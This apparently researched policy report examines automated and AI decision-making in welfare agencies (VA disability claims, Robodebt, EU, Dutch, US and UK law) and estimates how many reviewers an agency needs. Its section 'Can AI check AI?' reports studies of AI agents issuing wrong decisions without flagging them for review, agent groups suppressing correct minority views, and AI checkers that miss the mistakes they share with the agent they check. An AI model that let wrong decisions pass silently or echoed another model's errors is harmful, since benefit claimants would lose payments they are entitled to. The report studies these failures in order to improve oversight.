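During this time, VA checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly and reached the right outcome, but its checklist for automated decisions left out most of the legal requirements for decisions and letters. VA used a fuller checklist for employees' decisions.

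### What the employee sees before signing

On 13 July 2026, Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that VA had enough trained employees. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that she said VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its automation and AI pilots often produced incorrect information. She also said some examiners felt more like unpaid software testers. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that she based the complaint about incorrect information on accounts from VA employees.

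Orifici's statement is consistent with the automatic grants to survivors, because those are not disability claims. But someone who heard only his answer might think that VA makes no automated decisions. The inspector general had a similar concern about VA's modernisation plan, in which VA did not tell Congress that it makes some grants without human involvement.

VA employees still decide disability claims, but increasingly from evidence that software has selected. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse that gathering and digesting evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was one of the quickest parts. The software, Automated Decision Support, speeds up the evidence work. If it overlooks a hospital report, nothing in the summary it gives the employee shows that a document is missing.

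The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that the tool missed relevant information, failed to recognise duplicates and identified false evidence. VA made changes, which the inspector general has since accepted. The report also pointed out that staff must still search the evidence themselves, even with the tool's summary. Employees will save a lot of time only if they rely on the summary instead of searching thoroughly, but then their signatures add little protection against missing evidence.

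Jason Anderson, who decided claims at VA until May 2025, called the tool "really hit or miss" and often had to find what it had overlooked. Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that employees still blame the tool for errors that can delay benefits or lead to their denial. These accounts show that people catch some of the tool's mistakes, but not what share they catch.

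VA's accuracy figures don't settle this either. In April 2026, officials told Congress that accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years, but that figure counts each medical issue separately, and a claim can contain several. Measured by whole claims, accuracy was 83.31%, so about one claim in six contained a mistake. The two figures can both be correct. If a claim has three issues, each with a 94% chance of being right, and the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.94³, or 83%.

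Before spring 2022 the figure was closer to 97%. It fell after VA hired thousands of new employees, who needed time to learn, so neither the fall nor the partial recovery is good evidence about the software. VA specialists already review three to five random claims per employee each month. If they worked from the original files and recorded whether the summary or the employee introduced each mistake, VA would know how often the summaries lead to errors.

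### Fewer staff and shorter queues

VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, so losing 2,700 would undo about a quarter of that hiring. It has also relied on overtime. In 2025 it raised the mandatory amount from 20 to 25 hours a month, though overtime was mandatory for only part of the year.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the Social Security Administration cut 8,000 jobs, or 14% of its workforce, leaving it with fewer employees than at any time since 1967 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025*). More than 3,000 of those who left in the first year had helped visitors and callers, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. Managers moved thousands of other employees into new roles to fill the gaps.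 Kathleen Romig, a policy analyst at the center, told Government Executive (2025) that a claims representative or disability examiner typically needs two years to become proficient. Someone who moved into such a job in mid-2025 would still be learning it in June 2026.

The agency's pending disability claims nevertheless fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000 twenty months later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). This may be partly because fewer people applied. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that disability claims in the first half of 2025 were 7% lower than a year earlier, and that callers faced long waits or reached offices that could not help them. If people give up before applying, there is no decision to review, so even a perfect quality sample would miss them.

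The Kansas labor department has shortened training for new staff from eight weeks to two, while software takes over simpler claims. New employees may therefore start on harder cases with less preparation, although the new system may also be much easier to use.

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, argued that cuts had left agencies with too few staff and contractors to keep a person involved at every step. He called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He used broad terms, but he was talking about IT work and network security. He did not propose removing people from decisions about food assistance, which his department also oversees.

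Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff. The agents would have a minimal role and access. They could run without a person only if the agency had a good risk management system, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring and "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every user and program instead of trusting those already inside. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, disagreed at the same event and supported keeping humans in the loop.

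Such safeguards are useful in casework too, since they stop an agent from changing thousands of files it has no reason to open. But an agent that can read only one file and write only one letter can still refuse benefits to someone entitled to them. Network monitoring would not catch this error, because the agent would have acted within its permissions.

### How an agent's errors differ from a fixed rule's

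An agent's mistakes are harder to diagnose than a fixed rule's because they are less regular. Suppose software reads letters in which employers correct an earlier pay report. A faulty rule gets all of them wrong, while an agent misreads one in five. A reviewer finds one mistake and pulls ten similar files. All ten are wrong if the faulty rule handled them, but if the agent did, there is a 38% chance that she finds no more than one error, and she may well conclude that the first was a one-off.

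A random sample detects errors equally well whether an agent or a rule caused them. But when an agent caused them, the agency has no quick way to find everyone else affected.

An old computer system at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrongly closed veterans' appeals without telling them, and as many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025 could now be reopened, U.S. Medicine reports. Under a proposed settlement, VA would automatically audit 28,558 files and let nearly 65,000 more people request a review. The fault went on for decades, but VA can at least use its records to list the cases that may have been affected. By contrast, if an AI agent misreads a case, an agency might have to decide every similar case again.

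VA says it updates Automated Decision Support every six to eight weeks. Some updates may change nothing important, but any change to a model can remove one kind of mistake and introduce another. An agency that checks five random decisions a week will have checked only 30 to 40 before the next update. If 1% of decisions are wrong, there is a 67% to 74% chance that it will have found no errors by then. With 50 checks a week, it would very probably find at least one before the next update.

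Agents also give plausible reasons for wrong decisions. Early in 2026 VA refused a claim from Paul Rushing, an army veteran who had had a stroke. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the letter described medical problems unrelated to his own and cited a doctor's finding on something his doctor had never assessed. Rushing suspected someone had copied text from another veteran's letter. Whether a person or an AI wrote it, the mistake was obvious to him. An agent could describe his stroke accurately, cite the correct regulation and still give a false reason, which he and a hurried reviewer would be much more likely to accept. Thomas warned Congress that even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces its answers, which makes errors harder to detect.

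In other ways an agent is easier to test than a caseworker. Before an update, the agency can run the new version on thousands of old cases with known answers and see which results change. It can also give the agent the same case twice. If the agent misreads a letter one time in five at random, two attempts will disagree 32% of the time and both be wrong only 4% of the time, so disagreement is an easy way to pick cases for a person to check. But if a faint scan leads the agent to the same wrong figure every time, the attempts will agree and the comparison will miss the error.

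### Can AI check AI?

An AI checker could read every decision, which no agency can afford to have people do. How well it would catch mistakes depends largely on whether it tends to make the same ones as the AI it is checking.

In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) measured how often three AI systems made mistakes without warning on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment in advance. Two of the systems were standard AI agents. The third, Seck's own Cognitive Core, divides a decision into separate steps, including gathering evidence, checking it against rules and challenging the conclusion. It then either lets the decision go ahead or holds it for a person.

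One standard agent got six of the 11 cases right and the other got five. Their other answers were silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that went ahead without being flagged for review. Seck reports that Cognitive Core got ten right and made no silent errors, because it held its mistakes for a person to review. However, he describes two cases that it got wrong, which is inconsistent with a score of ten out of 11.

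With only eleven cases, Cognitive Core's true rate of silent errors could be as high as 24% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if it made none in the test. A system that held every case for a person would also make no silent errors, so an agency would also need to know how many correct decisions Cognitive Core held. The test does show that an agent's failure to flag a decision for review is poor evidence that the decision is right.

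The standard agents also shared a tendency to overturn refusals whether or not the patient met the criteria. If one of them checked the other's work, it would probably approve many of the same mistakes. Seck cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which groups of AI agents discussed 3,600 medical cases. Sometimes all the agents confidently agreed on a wrong answer. In 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the data, the group suppressed a correct minority opinion.

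Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A checker misses every mistake it would also have made and catches 80% of the others. It raises no false alarms.

| | No shared mistakes | 300 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the agent | 500 | 500 |
| Mistakes the checker catches | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 100 | 340 |

The checker is still useful in the second column, because it prevents 160 wrong decisions. But a manager who sees 160 warnings instead of 400 may wrongly think the agent has become more accurate.

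People can expose the problem by re-checking a small random sample of the decisions that the checker approved. In the second column, 340 of the 9,840 approved decisions are wrong, so re-checking 86 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, if reviewers recognise every error. The agency could also choose a checker built on a different model, but that model may have learned the same misunderstanding of the law. A better option is to give the checker evidence that the agent did not have, such as the employer's payroll records.

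### When claimants use AI too

Claimants also use AI. An 80-year-old Marine Corps veteran told The War Horse that he used ChatGPT to write the narrative for a disability claim, then proofread it several times before submitting it. Six weeks later, VA raised his payments by $2,000 a month. People who would once have given up can now write a competent application or appeal in an afternoon.

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand caused by such tools. They used language models to search 12 countries for candidate services and had people verify the results. Of 2,288 services, 84 met their conditions, which included evidence that demand had changed and a statement by officials or another credible source that AI was involved. Nine of the 84 cases, which came from 11 countries, concerned benefits and social protection. In half the cases, requests had become both more numerous and more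 complex.

The researchers say they cannot prove AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. But officials pointed to AI in 58 of the cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some submissions were more than 4,000 pages long.

A small increase in workload can overwhelm a review office that has little spare capacity. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month and receives 950. If appeals rise by 20%, to 1,140, the backlog grows by 140 a month. If longer letters also add 10% to the time each appeal takes, the office can decide only about 909, and the backlog grows by 231 a month. After a year, about 2,770 people are waiting, or three months' work. An agency that relies on appeals to discover its mistakes would hear about a new fault three months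 later than before.

This also means a longer queue is weak evidence of more mistakes. Katz reports that the number of pending "higher-level reviews", a second look veterans can request before going to the appeals board, has doubled since January 2025. Yet VA told Congress the share of decisions people appeal had stayed at about 11%. Both can be true if VA is making more decisions or reviewing them more slowly.

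Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 and made it harder to submit requests in 14. Japanese authorities, for example, used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Agencies can introduce such barriers quickly, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work, but the barriers deter poorer people and those less comfortable with computers. The researchers would rather agencies prepared, for instance with digital identity checks that let them limit requests per person.

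More complaints can also help an agency find its errors, if it can sort them. Hear Me Out, an Australian AI service that helps people complain about public institutions, handled more than 400 complaints in a six-month pilot in New South Wales. According to *The Moving Frontier* (2026), the service stores complaint information in a structured form without names, which can reveal patterns across institutions that no single complaint would show. Centrelink had no such record when people began to dispute averaged debts. If an agency responds to a surge in complaints by charging a fee, it will receive fewer weak complaints, but it may also miss some that would have revealed a fault.

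## What review and measurement does the law require?

In Australia, the European Union, the United States and Britain, the law usually makes someone responsible for an automated decision but rarely requires anyone to examine the case. Few rules require an agency to measure how often its decisions are wrong, and most of those exist to protect public money. The table covers ordinary benefit decisions in late 2026.

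| | Must a person review the decision? | Must the agency measure its error rate? | Must it publish the result? | Must it keep enough staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule | No |
| European Union | Not if a law allows the automated decision | No, though the AI Act includes monitoring duties | No | The AI Act requires trained overseers but no minimum number |
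| Netherlands | Not if the decision involves no profiling | No general rule | No general rule | No |
| United States | Federal agencies must oversee high-impact AI | Yes, for payments in programmes at risk | Yes, for the same programmes | Only for some quality checks |
| Britain | Only on request, after a solely automated decision | No general rule | No general rule | No |

### What the Robodebt commission asked for

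The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation, both asking the government only to "consider" acting. The first was a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second was a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, unfairness, bias and difficulty of use.

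An expert who read Robodebt's business rules would soon have found the income averaging, but could not have told from the rules alone how many debts were false. Someone had to compare debts with payslips to find that out, and neither recommendation explicitly requires such a check.

Carney quotes the Commission's view that human judgement is "a vital component" of social security and that a person should make the final decision in some cases. But the Commission did not recommend that a person review every debt.

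The Commission wanted better channels for staff warnings and tribunal rulings. It also wanted managers to consult frontline staff on new programmes, senior executives to spend some time in frontline jobs, and the tribunal to publish its important rulings.

### What Australia had done by late 2026

The Australian Government accepted the recommendations on frontline staff and said in its *Government Response* that Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, already had "a variety of mechanisms" for feedback. A year later, Services Australia had carried out 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to it, according to the government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* (2024). The remaining recommendation, on better governance of data matching, was only partly done. This count measures completed recommendations, so it does not show whether an officer who complained about averaging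 today would get a useful answer.

The tribunal changed more. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it, and can publish important first-tier decisions and send difficult cases to a panel whose rulings other members must take into account. Its president must also report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. By the end of July 2025, Carney reports, it had published 104 social security decisions, about one for every forty of the 4,358 social security cases it had closed by the end of June. Second-tier social security hearings are no longer public, so outsiders depend on what the tribunal chooses to publish.

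A 2025 law also requires public servants to help the Ombudsman with investigations. But the framework for automated decisions still doesn't exist, although the government consulted the public on it from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Carney criticises the consultation paper for ignoring monitoring and enforcement.

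In July 2026 the Australian Government again promised a framework in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Shepparton News reports that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, wanted a code of practice for the whole public service. The government has also set up an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million over four years, which the legal scholar Fraser considers too little for its tasks. More recently, the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

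Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. She argues in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that an algorithm made the final decisions on aged care funding for most of a year, and staff could not override its mistakes. After a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of "clearly incorrect" results. Her bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating and to let a person override high-risk decisions. It would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman audit powers, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). A power to override is weaker than a duty to open the case file, because an official may never use the power. The Ombudsman's audits could produce an error rate if auditors decided a random sample of cases again.

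From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from OAIC, the privacy regulator. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty can apply even if a person makes the final decision. At least 23 agencies were using automated decisions and only four explicitly said so on their websites, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). But Carney notes that the new duty requires agencies to reveal only that they use such a system, not how it works. The shop worker could learn that a computer had helped to calculate her debt without learning that it had averaged her income.

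### A decision-maker who never sees the case

Australian law can make a named person responsible for an automated decision without requiring them to do any work on it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains how to draft a law that allows automated decisions. Such a law typically treats the computer's decision as that of a nominated person, usually the minister or the head of the department. Social security law already attributes computer decisions to the department's secretary.

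This is useful in court because someone is always answerable for a decision. But no secretary can examine 20,000 cases a week. Ayres wanted there always to be a responsible person in the chain, and a law could achieve that without requiring anyone to check payslips.

Even a law that calls for judgement can fail if nobody changes the software. In April 2022 an amendment let officials decide whether to cancel certain unemployment payments, which they had previously been required to cancel. The system kept cancelling them automatically. Carney reports that the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would again always be involved in such penalties.

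### Would Australia catch a lawful Robodebt?

Robodebt ended because averaging was unlawful. Carney asks what would happen to a lawful scheme that was otherwise the same, such as one with a blatant mathematical or factual error, or to a sophisticated AI system that promised equally attractive savings. He then traces a wrong decision through the reformed system in four steps.

The first question is whether people would find out how the scheme worked. They might learn that it was automated, but the details could stay secret if they were in Cabinet documents. The Commission wanted to end the automatic exemption of these documents from freedom of information requests, but the government refused.

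People could then ask for a review, and the department could no longer keep rulings against it quiet as easily as it did during Robodebt. But if a new scheme issued 20,000 wrong decisions a week and the same share reached external review as under Robodebt, the tribunal would see only ten of each week's wrong decisions.

Next, the tribunal's president would have to recognise a common fault and refer it. The agency would have three months to report what it had done, and in that time the scheme would issue another 260,000 decisions. Nothing guarantees that the agency would meet the deadline or correct the fault.

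Finally, ministers and officials would have to give up the savings, and their record on this is mixed. After a tribunal ruled in 2024 that Services Australia had assigned earnings to the wrong fortnights, officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. In Britain, after rulings on a similar problem in Universal Credit, the government refused to change the system because rebuilding it would cost too much.

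The Australian earnings case was also the first real use of the new referral power. The tribunal's president referred it in December 2024, and the revived Administrative Review Council declined to hold an inquiry in March 2025. Carney praises the speed of the referral. However, the Ombudsman had already published a report on the same fault in August 2023, so the referral is little evidence that the tribunal would discover a new problem.

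Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but do too little about mass errors. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He also thinks the public should have full access to the algorithms used in welfare, including the code on request, and that agencies should replace commercial software whose makers insist on secrecy. He would start large savings schemes as trials, though the finance department would have to accept that the savings might shrink.

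He opposes lighter rules for systems that officials classify as low-risk. The system in the earnings case caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, and small errors added up over the years. Officials might still have classified it as low-risk, because each fortnight's error was often small.

Carney's test is a thought experiment, so it can identify weak points but cannot measure how often they would let a fault through. His proposed regulator could also repeat the Ombudsman's failure in 2017, when the office had strong powers but did not use them. To do better, the regulator would need to compare decisions with the underlying evidence, including decisions nobody had challenged.

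### The European right to avoid a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it.

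Benefit agencies mostly need the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions authorised by law. The authorising law has to contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't explicitly require these to include a human reviewer. Under the other two exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent, the person is entitled to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

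Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can also try to avoid it by having an official approve each decision. An official who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. European data protection authorities advise that her involvement counts only if it is meaningful, rather than a token approval, and she has the authority and competence to change the result. But Article 22 sets no minimum review time and does not list the evidence she must read, so someone has to challenge the arrangement to find out whether it is lawful.

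The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it to decide whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a benefits office could not avoid the rule on automated decisions by having an official sign off on all of a risk model's results.

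### The AI Act's unfinished timetable

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on their output, override results and stop the system. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

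The Act also requires developers to state how accurate a system is and to keep collecting data on its performance after they sell it. Agencies must monitor how it operates and report serious incidents. None of this measures how often the final decisions are wrong. For example, the Dutch tax office might have wanted a model to spot missing signatures. The model could have been very accurate while officials still wrongly reclaimed a whole year's benefit because one signature was missing.

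These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems. Many agencies have longer anyway, because the Act as adopted gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless the systems' design changes significantly. Bans on a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

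The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. A tool that only prepares material for an assessment can also fall outside the high-risk category, provided it does not profile people. An agency might use this exception for software that summarises files. Carney cites the Dutch researcher Maarten Bouwmeester, who criticises the EU's approach more broadly for failing to cover important automated systems.

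### What the Netherlands changed

Dutch law has used the exception for authorised decisions since 2018. An agency may automate a decision if this is necessary to meet a legal duty or carry out a public task, and if the decision does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The agency must protect people's interests, but the law does not specifically require it to offer human intervention, because the agency can rely on the ordinary right to object.

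The most important changes after the scandal were to the benefit rules. In 2020 parliament allowed proportionate repayment and added a hardship clause like the one the government had refused in 2004. A caseworker who finds a missing signature no longer has to reclaim the whole year's benefit.

The government also opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. That year the House of Representatives passed a motion calling for a mandatory human rights assessment before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Such a motion puts pressure on ministers but does not bind agencies as a law would. Parents can use the register to find out which software an agency uses, but nobody can calculate an error rate from a description of the software.

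### High-impact AI in the United States

The main US rules on federal agencies' use of AI come from M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or access to important services. This applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so having an official sign off doesn't exempt an agency from the rules.

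By April 2026, agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and limited pilots are exempt. Agencies publish lists of their AI systems and summaries of the waivers. The memorandum does not require them to publish an error rate for decisions or to employ a particular number of reviewers.

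The phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. The Department of Veterans Affairs could argue that its employees base disability decisions on the evidence and that the AI summary only helps them find that evidence. The memorandum also doesn't bind state agencies, which decide claims for unemployment insurance and food assistance.

The Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019 requires federal agencies to publish statistically valid estimates of improper payments in programmes at significant risk of making them. A programme is at significant risk if its improper payments may exceed $100 million a year, or both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending. The Act applies whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent made the mistake. But the estimates cover payments, so an agency can comply without finding out how many people it wrongly refused.

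### Britain's right to ask for a person

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits.

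The safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so in principle an agency cannot avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. But the Act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, evidence or training, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Human intervention, like an appeal, helps only people who ask for it, so an agency can comply with the Act and leave most of its errors in place.

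British law, like Australian law, can assign a computer's decision to someone who has not seen the case. Since 1998, social security law has allowed a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. That officer might look after the system without reviewing any claims.

A government policy, not a statute, requires central government departments to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools. UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* would have gone further by requiring impact assessments, but this private member's bill has not become law. The Department for Work and Pensions publishes an annual estimate of fraud and error, but no general law requires every agency to do the same.

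### The few rules that set a number

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in only one case. When an agency uses AI to identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control. The Act sets no minimum for benefit decisions.

American rules set minimum sample sizes for quality checks of food assistance and unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor requires most states to check at least 480 paid unemployment claims a year, and 150 of each of three kinds of refusal. If a fault made 1% of payments wrong, 480 random checks would almost certainly include at least one wrong payment. If it made 1% of one kind of refusal wrong, 150 random checks would have a 22% chance of missing them all.

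The food assistance rules also come closest to a staffing requirement. Each state must employ "sufficient" staff to carry out its quality checks, and reviewers must have no prior knowledge of the household or the decision. The rules don't define "sufficient", but the required sample size allows a rough estimate. If one check takes a day and a reviewer works 220 days a year, a large state needs about eleven full-time reviewers to complete 2,400 checks. The same estimate can't be made for the caseworkers who make the original decisions, because the rules set no minimum time for examining a claim.

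## What minimum staff and measurements should an agency keep?

An agency can estimate how many reviewers it needs from the work they should do, much of which auditors, researchers and public bodies have described. Neither the law nor the auditors who have investigated failed systems specify a number.

### What auditors and researchers recommend

HMRC's travel-data scheme shows how a staffing problem can remove a check. HMRC planned to run the rollout with experienced tax credits staff, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It thought the payroll check required too much judgement for them, and in May 2025 a workshop of working-level staff moved the check to the end of the process. The National Audit Office recommends that HMRC identify the staff a scheme needs in advance and, if it can't get them, reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to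 go ahead.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a voluntary guide for Australian agencies, recommends having a trained officer who can make a decision by hand and explain it when the software fails. Agencies should also test the software after every change, record each step of a decision and, before launch, have a plan for correcting mass errors. In August 2025, after investigating automatic benefit cancellations, the Ombudsman again called for continuous testing, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), written by government drafters, calls it good practice for a law that allows automated decisions to require the agency to publish its quality checks.

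In 2004 Australia's Administrative Review Council proposed an independent panel to oversee automated systems. Its members would include the auditor-general, the Ombudsman and groups representing the people affected. Meers and colleagues were still suggesting something similar 13 years later, after Robodebt.

Most of this advice comes from studies of individual failures. These studies provide good evidence of what was missing in each case, but whether the proposed remedy would have worked is a matter of judgement.

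For nearly 15 years, lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, reviewed a random 5% to 10% of draft rulings. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the ruling. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues examined almost 600,000 cases in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019) and found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They blame the program's design, because the board also used the reviews to measure its own accuracy, and correcting errors conflicted with getting a good score.

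Elizabeth Curda (2023), in *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process*, told Congress that the board's reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors and that judges could ignore their advice. In 2018 the board reported 94% accuracy while increasing its output by 62%, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, from the Stanford institute SIEPR. Yet in the three years Curda examined, the court above the board sent back about 80% of the rulings that veterans appealed, often because the board had not explained its findings properly. Reviewers who count only undebatable errors will miss many of the faults a court would find, though the 80% figure is not the board's error rate.

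### Six things to keep

A random sample is therefore only part of a sensible minimum:

| What to keep | Why | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly quality sample of every decision type, including refusals, decided again from the evidence | It includes people who never complain | Statistics and long American practice; the sample size is a judgement |
| People who can overturn decisions | Advice alone may change nothing | The veterans' board is good evidence of the problem; the number of people depends on the workload |
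| A channel for staff warnings, with a written answer by a deadline | Staff often see a fault first | Several cases show early warnings; whether a better channel would have worked is a judgement |
| A team able to inspect the rules, data and code | Results can look normal when the system has changed | Individual cases |
| Someone outside the programme with power to suspend it | Managers with savings targets have a reason to continue | Mostly judgement, based on repeated failures |
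| A comparison with the old process before staff leave | Nobody can repeat it properly afterwards | Logic, and HMRC's difficulty in comparing its pilot with the rollout |

HMRC needed the inspection team because a manager watching the number of matches could not have spotted a change in how the Home Office searched for absences. In the pilot, the Home Office looked for absences during the previous 12 months. For the rollout, it searched five years of travel records, which HMRC had not planned. The share of families it matched stayed about the same, so HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made it more likely that parents would have to explain an absence from before their child was born. Someone who examined the data request could have spotted this problem.

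HMRC also had outside oversight from a cross-government board, which had approved the data sharing. But the board's remit did not cover what HMRC did with the data, and HMRC did not have to report that it had moved the payroll check. The person with power to suspend a programme therefore needs authority over the decisions themselves. That person should have no savings target, and anyone who overrules them should have to give written reasons.

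### Comparing software with the people it replaces

People also make wrong decisions, as UWV's incapacity payments showed, so an agency should judge software by whether it makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than the process it replaces. It can do that only if it has measured the mistakes of both.

HMRC's figures show why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough. HMRC confirmed that 54% of the families it investigated in the pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. But between the two, HMRC moved the payroll check, lengthened a letter and searched more years of travel data, and it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone. The National Audit Office could not say how much each change contributed to the difference.

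A better method is to have experienced staff and the software independently decide the same randomly chosen cases. Other reviewers then determine the right answers from the evidence. If staff get 5% wrong and the software 3%, comparing 1,500 decisions from each will usually reveal the difference, but 300 will usually be too few. The agency should do this before the experienced staff leave, because replacements who have worked only with the software would make the old process look worse than it was.

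### Fifty-two reviewers for a million decisions

An agency that makes one million decisions a year, 100,000 of each of ten types, would need 12 reviewers to check 300 decisions of each type every quarter. That is 12,000 checks a year. If each check takes 90 minutes, a reviewer who works 1,500 hours a year can do 1,000 of them.

If people dispute 3% of decisions and each dispute takes two hours, disputes take another 60,000 hours, or 40 more reviewers. The total is 52, not counting their managers, the inspection team or the staff who answer warnings. It changes a great deal with the assumptions:

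| Assumption | Reviewers for the sample | Reviewers for disputes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| 300 checks of each type once a year | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| 300 checks a quarter for each of five groups within each type | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Each check takes 8.4 hours | 67 | 40 | 107 |
| People dispute 1% of decisions | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| People dispute 6% of decisions | 12 | 80 | 92 |
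| Each dispute takes four hours | 12 | 80 | 92 |

If the agency doubled its caseload without adding new types of decision, it would still need 12 reviewers for the sample but would need 80 for disputes. The agency has little control over the number of disputes, which can rise suddenly when claimants start using AI to write appeals.

The 8.4-hour average comes from the US Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024), which describes how states check unemployment claims. Checking a paid claim takes 10.2 hours, including 3.6 for recording, reviewing and reporting the result, and checking a refused claim takes a little under seven. Reviewers contact the claimant, former employers and companies where the claimant applied for work. Ninety minutes may be enough when the evidence is already in the file, but it is probably too short when the reviewer has to obtain payslips.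 An agency should time its first hundred checks before it decides how many staff it needs.

Employing staff costs American states an average of $58.13 an hour. At that rate, the 12 reviewers would cost about $1 million a year, or $1 per decision, and the 67 would cost almost $6 per decision. Employers and claimants must also spend time answering questions. The spending on reviewers is like an insurance premium, though a finance department may see it as wasted in most years because most agencies will never have a Robodebt. Nobody knows the odds of such a failure well enough to calculate how much an agency should spend.

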